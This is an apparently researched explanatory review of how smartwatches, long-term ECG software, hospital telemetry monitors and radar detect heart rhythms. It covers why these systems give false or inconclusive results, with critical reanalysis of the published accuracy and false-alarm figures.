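Software can misclassify the rhythm even when the recording is clean. Suppose a heart beats every 800 milliseconds and one extra beat arrives early, after 500. A pause of 1,100 milliseconds usually follows before the normal rhythm resumes. In a run of ten intervals, that beat raises RMSSD, a measure of variation between successive intervals, from 0 to 245 milliseconds. A program that uses only beat timing can mistake a few such beats in 30 seconds for AF.

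In 2022 Hugo-Pierre Racine, Marc Strik and colleagues at Bordeaux University Hospital published what was then the largest study of how other heart conditions affect the Apple Watch's ECG app. They gave 734 consecutive hospital patients a 12-lead ECG and then a 30-second recording on a Series 5 watch. According to the publisher's press release, *Are smartwatch health apps to detect atrial fibrillation smart enough?* (2022), the app correctly identified 78% of the patients with atrial fibrillation and 81% of those without it. Heart-rhythm specialists reading the same traces correctly identified 97% and 89%, respectively.

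About one patient in five got no automatic diagnosis. Strik told the medical news site The Hospitalist that 60% of these failures came from a poor trace, 34% from a slow heart rate and 6% from a fast one. The app did not give a diagnosis when the heart rate was below 50 or above 150 beats a minute.

The app was right about 437 of the 539 patients in normal rhythm, which is the 81%. It gave no result for 95 and wrongly reported AF in seven, so the rate of false AF results was 1.3%, not 19%. The Hospitalist also gives a sensitivity of 69% instead of 78%, apparently because it groups 33 patients who had flutter or a related rhythm with the 154 who had AF.

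The same counting affects the study's best-known finding, that extra beats roughly tripled the risk of a false positive. Only seven people got a false AF result, but the researchers also counted inconclusive results as false positives, which brought the total to 102. HealthDay (2022) reports that 19% of these patients, or about 19 people, had second- or third-degree heart block, in which some or all signals from the upper chambers fail to reach the lower ones. At most seven of them can have had a false AF result, and heart block often slows the pulse below 50, so most of the reported eightfold increase in risk with heart block must come from inconclusive results. Extra beats probably cause false AF results, as the timing example suggests, but seven cases are too few to tell how often.

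Other heart conditions made AF harder for the app to detect. Of the 58 patients with AF or flutter whom the app missed or couldn't classify, 36% had slowed conduction in the lower chambers and 12% had a pacemaker controlling the heartbeat. A pacemaker can keep the lower chambers beating regularly while the upper ones fibrillate, and Strik said the app relied only on variation in the timing of heartbeats. The link with slowed conduction surprised the researchers.

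The specialists scored higher, but they also labelled 59 of 580 patients without AF as having it. The 580 included the patients with flutter, so the comparison with the app's seven errors is somewhat unfair. Still, the app avoided many false AF results by giving no result for difficult recordings.

The range of heart rates in which a smartwatch ECG can check for AF differs between makers. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) lists 50–150 beats a minute for Apple, 50–120 for Samsung and 50–100 for Withings. Untreated AF often raises the heart rate above 100, so the narrower ranges exclude many of the people the test is meant to find.

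### Watches and rings compared

In the British study, each patient used both an Apple Watch and Sky Labs' CART Ring. The watch did not classify 20.1% of recordings, and the ring did not classify 1.9%. When these recordings are counted as errors, sensitivity was 69.1% for the watch and 84.6% for the ring. Excluding them nearly closes the gap, with sensitivities of 84.8% for the watch and 86.4% for the ring.

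The ring's specificity was also higher, at 89.9% against 72.6% for the watch, because unclassified recordings counted as errors and the ring nearly always gave an answer. If those recordings were spread evenly between people with and without AF, the ring gave a false AF result to about 8% of the people without AF and the watch to about 7%. The researchers enrolled patients in 2021 and 2022 and tested the first version of Apple's algorithm, which couldn't check for AF above 120 beats a minute, so newer watches may do better. Staff also supervised every recording, which probably made the signals cleaner than they would be at home.

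*Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* compared Apple, Samsung and Withings watches on the same 200 people, half of them in AF. The Apple Watch correctly classified 87 of the people in AF and 86 of those in normal rhythm, gave one false AF result and left 19 recordings unclassified. Only four of the 19 were due to a poor trace. *Are Wearable ECG Devices Ready for Hospital at Home Application?* reports that the Withings watch did less well than the other two and that the researchers excluded people with flutter or pacemakers. These exclusions made the task easier than in Bordeaux.

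The ranking of brands changes from study to study. Among 222 patients in *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches*, only 5% of recordings from the Withings ScanWatch were uninterpretable, compared with 31% from the Kardia 6L, which records six leads. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, which pooled 26 studies, found a sensitivity of 97% for Samsung, 94% for Apple and 89% for Withings. The differences between brands were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for study size.

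Even the pooled figures for one brand differ. Iqhrammullah and colleagues put the sensitivity of the Apple Watch's automatic ECG reading at 84%, while *Diagnostic Accuracy of Apple Watch Electrocardiogram for Atrial Fibrillation* puts it at 94.8%. The treatment of unreadable recordings may partly explain the difference. The review of 26 studies counts a missed case only when the watch reported normal rhythm, so an inconclusive result in someone with AF doesn't lower the sensitivity. In its table, low-quality recordings made up 2.9% to 33.7% of the total in studies of Apple Watch ECGs.

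### Three ways to score the same recordings

A study of 296 people at a teaching hospital in Ireland, published in November 2025, measured how much this choice matters. The researchers scored the same Apple Watch recordings in three ways:

| Treatment of inconclusive results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Counted as errors | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Repeated, with up to three attempts | 92.2% | 91.0% |

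Excluding the failures shows how reliable the watch's results are when it gives one. Counting them as errors assumes the wearer gives up after one attempt. Most people would try again, so the third method, which the researchers call "intention-to-diagnose", is the most realistic.

The percentages fit a group of 64 people with AF. On the first attempt the watch classified 50 correctly and two incorrectly, and was inconclusive for 12. Repeats raised the number of correct results to 59, compared with an expected 61 if every new attempt had the same chance of success as the first. The shortfall was larger in people without AF. Repeats raised specificity from 81% to 91%, but independent attempts would have raised it to about 97%. An inconclusive result evidently tends to recur in the same person, since a cause such as a heart rate of 45 beats a minute will probably still be present two minutes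 later.

The researchers also ran a neural network on the recordings. With inconclusive results counted as errors, it had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 96.1%. Allowing repeats barely changed these figures, because the network produced 92% fewer inconclusive results than the watch's own software. Its answers were also more consistent from one recording to the next, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96, against 0.77 for the watch's software. The study covered only one hospital, and the company PulseAI helped to fund it. But the result suggests that many of the recordings the watch rejects contain enough information for a diagnosis.

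Human readers can interpret many smartwatch ECGs that the software cannot classify. Iqhrammullah and colleagues found that people had difficulty reading only 3% of smartwatch ECGs, and that their sensitivity was 96%, compared with 86% for the automatic readings. Pepplinkhuizen, Hoeksema and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram*, tested 74 patients before and after a shock treatment to restore normal rhythm. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* reports that the watch could not classify 27.9% of these patients' first recordings, while physicians could not classify 1.6%.

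A sensitivity figure based on repeated tests is still incomplete if it leaves out recordings that never gave a result. For the study by Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues, the review gives a sensitivity of 94.6% with repeats and 66.2% with inconclusive first attempts counted as errors. The study had 65 recordings of AF, and no whole number out of 65 comes to 94.6%, but 53 out of 56 does. If the figure was calculated that way, nine cases still had no result after three attempts, and the watch detected 82% of all the AF. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports a similar gap in a study of 262 people who used a Withings watch, with a sensitivity of 96.3% excluding results labelled "noise" or "other" and 77.0% including them.

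### Two weeks of ECG read by software

With recordings that last for days, the main risk is overlooking an arrhythmia among a million normal beats. Technicians usually review the recording with the help of software and select episodes for a doctor. To find out whether software could replace the technicians, Johnson and colleagues compared a classifier called DeepRhythmAI with the 167 technicians who had already analysed the same 14,606 recordings during normal care in the United States. The recordings came from a portable two-lead recorder and lasted up to 31 days.

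DeepRhythmAI combines several neural networks, some of which follow the rhythm over a long stretch while others examine the detailed shape of the signal. A separate network checks apparent pauses, because an electrode that loses contact can produce a flat line that looks like a stopped heart. The developers trained this network on 11,670 strips with real pauses and 20,292 with noise or electrode faults.

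The program missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. These arrhythmias included AF of at least 30 seconds, longer runs of VT, long pauses and complete heart block. A miss meant overlooking every episode of that arrhythmia in the recording. The technicians' risk of a miss was 7.8 times the program's for one or two days of monitoring and 17.9 times for eight days or more. The gap was smaller for AF alone, where the technicians' sensitivity was 90.5%, about nine points below the program's. It was widest for complete heart block, which the technicians found in only 53% of the patients who had it.

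The program made 12 false findings per 1,000 patient-days, and the technicians made 5. Recordings averaged about two weeks, so this is one false finding in every six recordings for the program and one in every 14 for the technicians. In 1,000 patients, the program would find roughly 40 more diagnoses than the technicians and produce about 100 more false findings, or two to three for each additional diagnosis. That seems worthwhile if a doctor reviews the findings afterwards, since rejecting a false strip is quick and a missed heart block can be fatal. Few of the extra false findings come from AF. The program's weak points are VT, pauses and heart block. For VT, 27% of its findings were true, compared with 68% of the technicians'.

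The comparison doesn't count arrhythmias that both the program and the technicians missed, so the true miss rates could be higher. The technicians worked with older software, and better tools might have helped them. Medicalgorithmics makes both the program and the recorder, and some of its employees co-wrote the study. The study also provides little evidence about watches, which record one lead for 30 seconds.

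### From misread beats to daily alarms

A chest sensor can use an accelerometer to help tell movement from arrhythmia, as some wristbands do. In *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, Boulanger (2026) trained a network with one branch for the ECG and another for movement. The network learns how much weight to give each branch for each beat, and labels the beat as normal or abnormal.

The training data were 48 half-hour ECGs from a standard research database that has no movement recordings. Boulanger added electrode noise to the ECGs and generated artificial accelerometer signals that grew stronger as the noise increased. In tests on this kind of data, with noise as strong as the heartbeat, accuracy was 63.8% with the ECG alone and 95.0% with the accelerometer signal added. Such a large gain is hard to explain, because the artificial signal indicates how much noise there is but not the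 shape of the heartbeat underneath.

The test with real movement is more informative. It used recordings from 20 healthy volunteers resting, gesturing, walking and running. They all had a normal rhythm, so every abnormal label was an error. When the network used the accelerometer, the average error rate over six activities fell from 14.0% of beats to 4.7%. The rate fell from 2.3% to 0.9% at rest and from 36.2% to 10.4% during running.

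Boulanger multiplies 4.7% by 100,000 heartbeats a day to get 4,700 false alarms, compared with 14,000 for the ECG alone. But 4,700 is the number of misread beats, and no usable monitor would sound an alarm for each one. The 4.7% also weights running and resting equally. For a more typical day, Boulanger estimates 3.2%, or 3,200 misread beats, and someone who rested all day would have about 900.

The same error rate per beat can produce almost no false alarms or nearly a thousand a day, depending on how the errors cluster. Boulanger proposes a rule that requires five abnormal beats in a row before an alarm. If errors were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.047⁵, and a false alarm would occur about once in six weeks. If the day's 4,700 errors all came in separate runs of exactly five, there would be 940 false alarms. Longer runs would mean fewer alarms, since a single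 burst of 500 misread beats during a jog could count as one.

Boulanger assumes that the five-beat rule removes about 90% of false alarms, leaving fewer than 500 a day. He also assumes that further rules would bring the total below 50 while keeping sensitivity above 95% for sustained arrhythmias. The study didn't test those rules on continuous recordings. A five-beat rule would also discard isolated extra beats, which the network is trained to detect. None of the volunteers had an arrhythmia, so the movement test can't show whether the accelerometer makes the network miss real ones. Even 50 alerts a day would be a heavy load compared with a trial Boulanger cites, in which ECG patches gave five false alarms in 48 hours.

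## Hospital ECG telemetry: why bedside monitors raise false rhythm alarms

A hospital monitor has to raise an alarm within seconds, so it can't wait for five irregular readings out of six, as a watch does. It applies short rules to a few beats. A patient whose heartbeat happens to match one of those rules can set off thousands of alarms.

### From heartbeats to alarms

The software first finds QRS complexes by detecting sharp waves above a set voltage. It then compares the shape of each complex with a template of the patient's usual beat. A normal beat travels through the lower chambers along fast-conducting fibres, which makes the QRS complex narrow. A beat that starts in the lower chambers spreads more slowly through the muscle and produces a wide complex, which the software labels "ventricular".

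Rules then turn the labels into alarms. On the GE monitors that Drew and colleagues studied, six ventricular beats in a row at 100 a minute or more count as VT, and five to six seconds without a QRS complex count as asystole, or cardiac standstill. The Philips telemetry used as the standard of comparison in *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free … ECG monitoring system* (Thomas, Linnér and Dardashti, 2025) needs only five beats for VT and four seconds for asystole. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* gives the same two limits for the alarms in PhysioNet 2015, a widely used research collection. A burst of noise that looks like five wide beats would therefore set off some monitors and not others.

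Many monitors also check for noise. *Reducing False Alarm Rates and Workload in ICUs* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Mediana M50, a Korean monitor, does this. One test measures how widely the voltage varies along the baseline of the trace. Another measures the length of the trace through each QRS complex, because jagged noise makes it longer. If the baseline fails twice in a row, or a single QRS complex fails, the monitor leaves that stretch out of its analysis and displays "noise signal".

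### Why makers accept so many false alarms

When ventricular tachycardia (VT) persists, survival often depends on an electric shock within three minutes, according to UCSF School of Nursing's *Catching Cardiac Danger Earlier and More Accurately*. A missed episode can kill the patient, while a single false alarm briefly interrupts a nurse. Monitor makers therefore deliberately accept low specificity, as acknowledged in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, which has a co-author at GE Healthcare.

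A monitor counts a wave as a QRS complex, and therefore as a heartbeat, only if its voltage reaches a set threshold. When the heart's lower chambers stop, the upper ones may go on producing small P waves, and a monitor that counted these would display a heart rate for a patient with no pulse. To prevent this, the American standard sets a minimum of 0.15 millivolts for a wave to be counted. Drew and colleagues note that makers choose a higher threshold, such as 0.5 millivolts, and may require it in more than one lead. The higher threshold makes the monitor less likely to miss a real standstill (asystole), but it can also cause a false asystole alarm in a patient with small QRS complexes.

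Approval testing gives monitor makers little reason to improve specificity. Pelter, Carey and colleagues (2023), in *An annotated ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarm database*, report that makers seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration have tested their software on three sets of recordings, all more than 30 years old. The recordings come from portable two-channel recorders and last between 30 minutes and three hours. One set covers only 47 patients. Such recordings can't show how often a monitor will raise false alarms over several days in intensive care. Better tests might not solve the problem, because high sensitivity and a high positive predictive value have proved hard to achieve together for VT, according to the database paper *VTaC*.

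### A month of alarms in San Francisco

The most detailed count comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Drew and colleagues stored every waveform, setting and alarm from 77 intensive-care beds throughout March 2013. They included all 461 patients and published the results in 2014.

The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 for heart rhythm, 612,927 for vital signs outside their limits and 791,632 for technical problems. That is 53 per patient per hour of monitoring. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

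A third of the alarms, 854,901 in total, were for extra beats from the lower chambers. UCSF had already made these alarms silent. In the late 1960s doctors believed such beats led to VT, and nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs. A large trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Doctors stopped treating the beats, but monitors still report them.

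The researchers checked six types of rhythm alarm, all of which the hospital had set to sound:

| Alarm | Rule | Alarms checked | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic quivering of the lower chambers) | Coarse waves without QRS complexes | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | No QRS complex for about 5–6 seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| VT | At least 6 ventricular beats in a row at 100 a minute or more | 3,861 | 86.8% |
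| Pause | No QRS complex for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | At least 6 ventricular beats at 50–100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | At least 3 ventricular beats in a row at 50 a minute or less | 1,260 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 88.8% |

The nurse scientists accepted an asystole alarm as true if arterial pressure fell to near zero at the same moment, or if the medical record showed a cardiac arrest. They judged it false if any lead showed a QRS complex, or if the alarm lasted more than a minute with no record that staff had noticed a collapse. The one-minute rule is sensible because nobody stays well through a minute without a heartbeat. Pairs of annotators rated 300 alarms twice and agreed on 95% of them. Only 15 of the 12,671 alarms remained undecided.

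One patient accounted for 5,725 of these alarms, so the 88.8% may not be typical. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from everyone else were false too. The false-alarm rate for VT, by contrast, may be unusually low because it includes 334 true alarms from the patient with the implanted device. Without those, 95% of the VT alarms were false.

Of the other 168 true VT alarms, 93% were for episodes shorter than 30 seconds, the threshold for treatment. The 12 longer episodes occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Drew and colleagues therefore point out that delaying the alarm by 30 seconds would be too late. They suggest letting hospitals set a ten-second delay, which would have removed 85% of the 168 alarms.

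Even short runs of VT are linked to a higher risk of death. Vajta Gomez, Pelter and colleagues (2025), in *Association of ventricular tachycardia burden with 30-day in-hospital mortality*, followed 5,679 later intensive-care admissions at UCSF. Within 30 days, 7.5% of patients with no true VT died in hospital, compared with 24.1% of those with one or two episodes and 32.6% of those with three or more. After adjustment for age, heart disease and other risks, the odds of death in the two VT groups were still 2.5 and 3.7 times those of patients with no true VT. VT may be a sign of a failing heart rather than the cause of these deaths, but doctors would still want to know about it.

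False ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarms make it harder to tell which patients are at higher risk of death. *A new algorithm for an old problem* (Harvey, 2023) summarises an analysis of the same admissions. The bedside monitor raised a VT alarm in 30% of them, but experts confirmed VT in only 11.6%. Confirmed VT was associated with a higher risk of death, but having had a VT alarm was not.

The San Francisco count can't show how many arrhythmias the monitors missed, because the researchers examined only moments when an alarm sounded. They did find that several alarms preceded each of the 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests that month.

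### Movement and loose electrodes

Each limb lead measures the voltage between two electrodes, so one moving arm can distort several leads and leave another unaffected. In one false VT alarm that Drew and colleagues describe, six of the seven leads showed what looked like a dangerously fast rhythm, while lead III, which doesn't use the right-arm electrode, showed a normal heartbeat. The researchers guessed that the patient was right-handed and brushing their teeth. The movement also corrupted the breathing signal, which the monitor takes from the ECG electrodes, so the screen showed 162 breaths a minute. The screen displayed only two leads, neither of them lead III, so a nurse would have seen only the apparent VT.

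Chest compressions can also trigger false VT alarms. Pelter and colleagues found one during resuscitation, when the patient's heart had stopped and staff were pressing on the chest at a rate within the VT range.

A dried-out or detached electrode makes the signal jump or flatten. The monitor may then display a message such as "Lead I Fail", which refers to a pair of electrodes, one on each arm. Few nurses know which ones to check, according to Drew and colleagues, who recommend that monitors measure the electrical contact of each electrode and show which one is faulty.

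Noise caused fewer false alarms than the researchers expected. They rated the signal as poor in only 9% of the false alarms, and three-quarters of all the alarms they checked had clear waveforms in every lead. One patient's alarms strongly affect these percentages, and a brief movement can disturb an otherwise good trace. Still, fresh electrodes and better skin preparation would not have prevented most of the false alarms, because the software misread signals that a trained person could read easily.

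### When noise stops rhythm detection

When the GE monitors detect noise in the ECG signal, they first show a silent "Artifact" message and continue to look for arrhythmias. This message appeared 538,277 times during the month. If the noise persists, the monitors switch to "Arrhythmia Suspend", which stops all rhythm detection, and sound a continuous foghorn tone.

Monitoring software stops analysing the ECG when the signal is pure noise, because continuing would raise one false alarm after another. The patient then depends on someone hearing the monitor's alert and fixing the electrodes. Hospitals face this problem often. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* cites the Cleveland Clinic, where technicians in a central unit monitor patients on ordinary wards. Around 42% of the unit's notifications to staff concerned problems such as failed leads and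 interrupted telemetry. Among the heart-surgery patients whom Thomas and colleagues studied, interruptions to standard telemetry added up to nearly ten minutes per patient per day.

### Small beats and wide beats

The patient with 5,725 alarms had small QRS complexes in all the limb leads, and the monitor repeatedly missed them and raised alarms for pauses and asystole while the heart was beating steadily. The complexes in the chest lead were large enough throughout. Drew and colleagues found a visible QRS complex in at least one lead in 91% of false asystole alarms and 94% of false pause alarms, so software that used every available lead could have avoided most of them. Severe obesity and fluid around the heart can also shrink the complexes. Philips monitors have had the same problem as GE's. In an older research database, 90.7% of their asystole alarms were false.

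Monitors can also mistake ordinary beats for ventricular ones when the QRS complex is wide. In bundle branch block, one of the two main conducting pathways to the lower chambers fails, so part of the heart muscle contracts late and every QRS complex is wide. A pacemaker that stimulates the lower chambers has the same effect. At 80 beats a minute, a monitor that makes this mistake reports an accelerated ventricular rhythm. If fever or pain raises the rate above 100, it reports ventricular tachycardia (VT). Pelter and colleagues write that one such patient can generate hundreds of VT alarms.

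A person can often recognise bundle branch block by the P wave before each beat. The GE monitor has a mode that detects a pacemaker's electrical pulses, but a nurse has to switch it on. In the San Francisco study, staff had switched it on for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

A few patients with wide beats produced most of the false alarms. Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015), in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*, replayed the San Francisco recordings through GE's 2003 software, which the hospital had been using, and its 2012 successor. Twenty patients with pacemakers and four with bundle branch block, about 5% of all patients, accounted for 81.3% of the false alarms. The researchers, all GE employees, attributed these alarms to user settings or the patient's condition and excluded them. The newer software cut the remaining false alarms by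 66% without losing any true events.

That improvement is smaller than it sounds. If the new software didn't help the 24 excluded patients, it removed only about 12% of all the false alarms. The comparison also depends on nurses having left the older monitor at normal sensitivity for QRS complexes. When the researchers used its high-sensitivity setting for ten patients with small complexes, the new software's advantage fell from 66% to 18%. At normal sensitivity, the old software raised far more false alarms for those ten than the hospital recorded, so nurses had probably been using the higher setting and 18% is likely more accurate. Attributing bundle branch block alarms to the patient's condition is also generous to GE, since software could look for the P waves too.

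Even experts cannot classify some wide rhythms. Pelter and colleagues ran their own detection software on recordings from 5,320 intensive-care patients and found 22,325 possible episodes of VT. After up to three rounds of review, specialists judged 54% true and 29% false, and could not decide on the remaining 17%. Nearly all the undecided episodes involved a pacemaker, bundle branch block or both, and they came from only 17 patients.

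### Limits that do not suit the patient

One San Francisco patient had continuous AF and a heart rate averaging 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's upper alarm limit was 130. Over six days the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for AF, a total of 211 an hour. Most were presumably true, but the staff already knew about the AF and had not raised the limit or silenced the AF alarm.

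Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, blame factory settings that don't match the patients or the unit. In San Francisco, however, the hospital's own changes added alarms. The factory heart-rate limit of 150 would have prevented most of that patient's heart-rate alarms. The hospital also turned on the sound for pause and accelerated ventricular rhythm alarms, which were silent in the factory settings. These two types accounted for 6,600 of the 12,671 alarms the researchers checked.

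Accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment even when it is real, according to the guideline that Drew and colleagues cite. None of the 4,361 alarms for it was associated with an arrest, and after the study the hospital set the alarm back to silent. The hospital had reduced other alarms from the start. For example, runs of three to five ventricular beats triggered a single beep instead of the factory setting's continuous crisis tone.

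Nurses and doctors rarely adjust alarm limits for individual patients. In the operating rooms that *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* examined, only 1.9% of the alarms about the patient's condition came from limits that staff had changed.

For some alarms, a longer delay before sounding would help more than a different limit. In one 16-bed cardiac unit at UCSF, monitors that also tracked the ST segment for signs of poor blood supply to the heart raised 6,196 ST alarms in a month. Only 9% lasted longer than a minute, the minimum duration for diagnosing the condition. Drew and colleagues had found earlier that false ST alarms usually occurred because patients changed position in bed.

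### Newer monitors and other wards

Recent studies report much lower shares of false alarms on some monitors, but the studies are small. Oh and colleagues attached a Philips MX700 and the Mediana M50 to the same intensive-care patients at a South Korean hospital for three days, and a heart-rhythm specialist checked the alarms. In the first trial, with 17 patients, 29.5% of the Philips alarms and 71.8% of the Mediana alarms were false. The researchers then improved the M50's noise detection and ran a second trial with 11 new patients, in which 27.6% of the M50's alarms were false.

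The Philips monitor's share also fell, to 15.5%, although the researchers had changed only the M50. The second group of patients was probably easier to monitor, which would also explain part of the M50's improvement. The trials recorded only what happened when an alarm sounded, so they can't show whether the M50 now filters out real arrhythmias as well as noise.

Thomas and colleagues monitored 49 patients after heart surgery in Lund, Sweden, for a total of 998 hours in 2021. On the standard Philips telemetry, eight of 20 high-priority alarms were false, including six of the nine for ventricular tachycardia (VT). Among lower-priority alarms, 182 of 581 were false. The reviewer counted an alarm as false if its label was even slightly wrong, such as "pair" for a run of three extra beats, so a less strict reviewer might have counted fewer. The 601 rhythm alarms come to about 14 per patient per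 day.

A low share of false alarms is less reassuring if the monitor misses real events. A patch system worn by the same patients at the same time raised 361 true alarms for an extremely fast heart rate, while the standard telemetry raised nine. Some of that difference may come from how often each system repeats an alarm during one episode. The patch maker sponsored the study, and the reviewer knew which system had raised each alarm.

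Alarms remain frequent. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days, or one every 88 seconds for each occupied bed. Staff acted on 5% of them. Blood pressure caused 46% of the non-actionable alarms, compared with 19% for heart rhythm.

Outside intensive care, most alarms are technical. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* recorded 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals in October and November 2023, and 85% were technical. A typical monitor raised 11 to 15 alarms a day about the patient's condition and 34 to 89 about the equipment. The review *From perception to response* describes a study on ordinary wards in which a wearable sensor for heart rate, breathing and temperature raised 972 alerts, 90% of them technical. Reviewers judged 33 of the other 94 true and 41 false, and could not decide on 20. The sensor raised only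 4.5 alerts per patient per day, partly because a reading had to stay abnormal for at least 14 minutes. That delay may suit a slowly developing infection, but it would make the alerts useless for ventricular tachycardia.

Many monitored patients are also at low risk. *Comparison of Postoperative Continuous Wireless Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring with Traditional Telemetry* cites a study of emergency patients with chest pain and a low risk of heart trouble. Their monitors raised 4.7 alarms an hour, and monitoring changed the treatment of 0.2% of them.

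### Where the 72–99% range comes from

The often-quoted range of 72–99%, like several similar ranges, includes true alarms that needed no response. Harvey gives 68–99% for alarms that are "false or nonactionable". The 2026 paper *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* still uses 85–99% for "clinically insignificant" alarms. That range comes from a 2013 warning by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals.

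Some of the underlying studies separate false alarms from true but irrelevant ones. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes an older count of 2,942 intensive-care alarms of all kinds, of which 86% were false, 6% true but irrelevant and 8% clinically significant. *Ventricular tachycardia and in hospital mortality* cites a study in which only 1% of 1,786 ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarms were true. VT is one of the hardest rhythms to detect, so this extreme figure is a poor guide to alarms in general.

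The 88.8% false-alarm rate from San Francisco is clearly defined, but it covers only six rhythm alarms in intensive care, on software from 2003, so it shouldn't be generalized to all alarms or to current monitors. More recent evidence should come from a UCSF School of Nursing study that runs until 2028. It will compare current bedside monitors with two newer methods of detecting VT in 4,500 patients admitted in 2024 and 2025, half of them on a step-down telemetry ward.

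## Radar: measuring breathing and heartbeat from chest movement

Radar doesn't need electrodes or straps, which can come loose. Its radio waves pass through clothes and blankets and reflect mainly off the skin, so it can monitor people who would not tolerate cables. Nursing homes are an obvious place for it. Staff typically measure vital signs once or twice a day in American skilled nursing facilities and once a week in assisted living, according to *Validation of a Contactless Radar System* (Sharma, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026). Most of these researchers work for Circadia Health, which makes a bedside radar called the C300.

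According to *Development of remote radar based vital sign acquisition*, the first report of the method, in 1975, described a cat's breathing, and most tests since have been in laboratories with healthy volunteers.

### From echo to chest movement

Continuous-wave radar sends out a steady tone. It is very sensitive to movement but cannot measure distance, so the movement of a curtain behind the patient mixes with that of the chest in the signal. Ultra-wideband radar usually sends pulses lasting about a billionth of a second and measures distance by timing each echo. Frequency-modulated radar sends a tone that rises steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing tone has risen further, and the gap between the two frequencies gives the distance. About two-thirds of the datasets that Shirazi, Yongchareon and colleagues (2025) examined in *A survey on machine learning approaches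 for vital sign monitoring using radar* came from frequency-modulated radar.

A radar that measures distance divides the space in front of it into slices called range bins. Each slice is *c*/2*B* thick, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the width of the frequency band the radar uses. The C300 sweeps from 58.0 to 61.5 GHz, so its slices are 4.3 centimetres thick. A heartbeat moves the chest by a fraction of a millimetre, which is too little to detect from distance alone. The software uses distance to find the chest, then measures its movement from the echo's phase, which is the wave's position within its cycle.

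If the chest moves a distance *d* towards the radar, the path shortens by 2*d*, because the wave travels there and back. Each wavelength *λ* of path is one full cycle, or 2π radians. The change in phase is therefore

$$\Delta\phi = 2\pi\times\frac{2d}{\lambda}=\frac{4\pi d}{\lambda}$$

At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 millimetres, so a heartbeat of 0.2 millimetres changes the phase by about half a radian. The table gives the phase change in radians at four frequencies that researchers have used:

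| Frequency | Wavelength | 0.2 mm heartbeat | 5 mm breath | 20 mm shift in bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.25 GHz | 41 mm | 0.06 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| 24 GHz | 12.5 mm | 0.2 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 60 GHz | 5 mm | 0.5 | 12.6 | 50 |
| 140 GHz | 2.1 mm | 1.2 | 29 | 117 |

A higher frequency makes the heartbeat stand out better from the receiver's electronic noise, but not from other movements, because the signals from all movements grow in the same proportion. At every frequency in the table, the breath is 25 times as large as the heartbeat, and the shift in bed is 100 times as large as the heartbeat.

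The phase also repeats each time the chest moves 2.5 millimetres at 60 GHz, so software must count the cycles, a step called unwrapping. This works when the phase changes by less than half a cycle between samples. The 60 GHz radar that Szmola and colleagues used with stroke patients gave 20 phase values a second, so it could follow movement of up to 25 millimetres a second. Normal breathing moves the chest much more slowly. A patient who shifts 20 millimetres in half a second exceeds the limit, and the software may then add or lose whole cycles.

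### Movement, breathing and other people

A sudden shift in bed is hard to filter out because it contains a wide range of frequencies, including those of the pulse. *Vital Signs Monitoring with mmWave OFDM JCAS System* (Dobosz, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes laboratory tests of a 26.5 GHz system. When a volunteer sat at a desk and moved their head and arms, the radar measured 15 breaths a minute when the true rate was 18, and it gave no heart rate. The researchers could not reliably extract either rate from someone walking, which they call an open problem.

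Other researchers have had more success measuring heart rate while people walk. *A systematic review of non-contact medical IoT systems for physiological biomarker monitoring* cites a study in which the root mean square error stayed below 4.05 beats a minute while people moved at up to one metre a second, and below 6.85 on random routes. But a steady walk is fairly predictable, whereas turning over in bed also changes which part of the body faces the sensor.

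Breathing can produce a false heart rate even when the patient lies still. The chest doesn't rise and fall in a perfect sine wave, so its movement contains harmonics, which are weaker rhythms at two, three or more times the breathing rate. At 20 breaths a minute, the third harmonic falls at 60 a minute, a common resting pulse. If a breath moves the chest 25 times as far as a heartbeat does, a harmonic with 4% of the breath's amplitude is as strong as the pulse signal.

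Dobosz and colleagues ran into this problem when they monitored two seated people at once. The radar gave the farther person's pulse as 71.4 beats a minute when it was actually 87. The wrong figure is close to four times the 18 breaths a minute that the radar measured for that person. The true pulse was also present in the signal, as a smaller peak. This error resembles cadence lock in watches, and a quality check for a clean, regular rhythm will miss it too.

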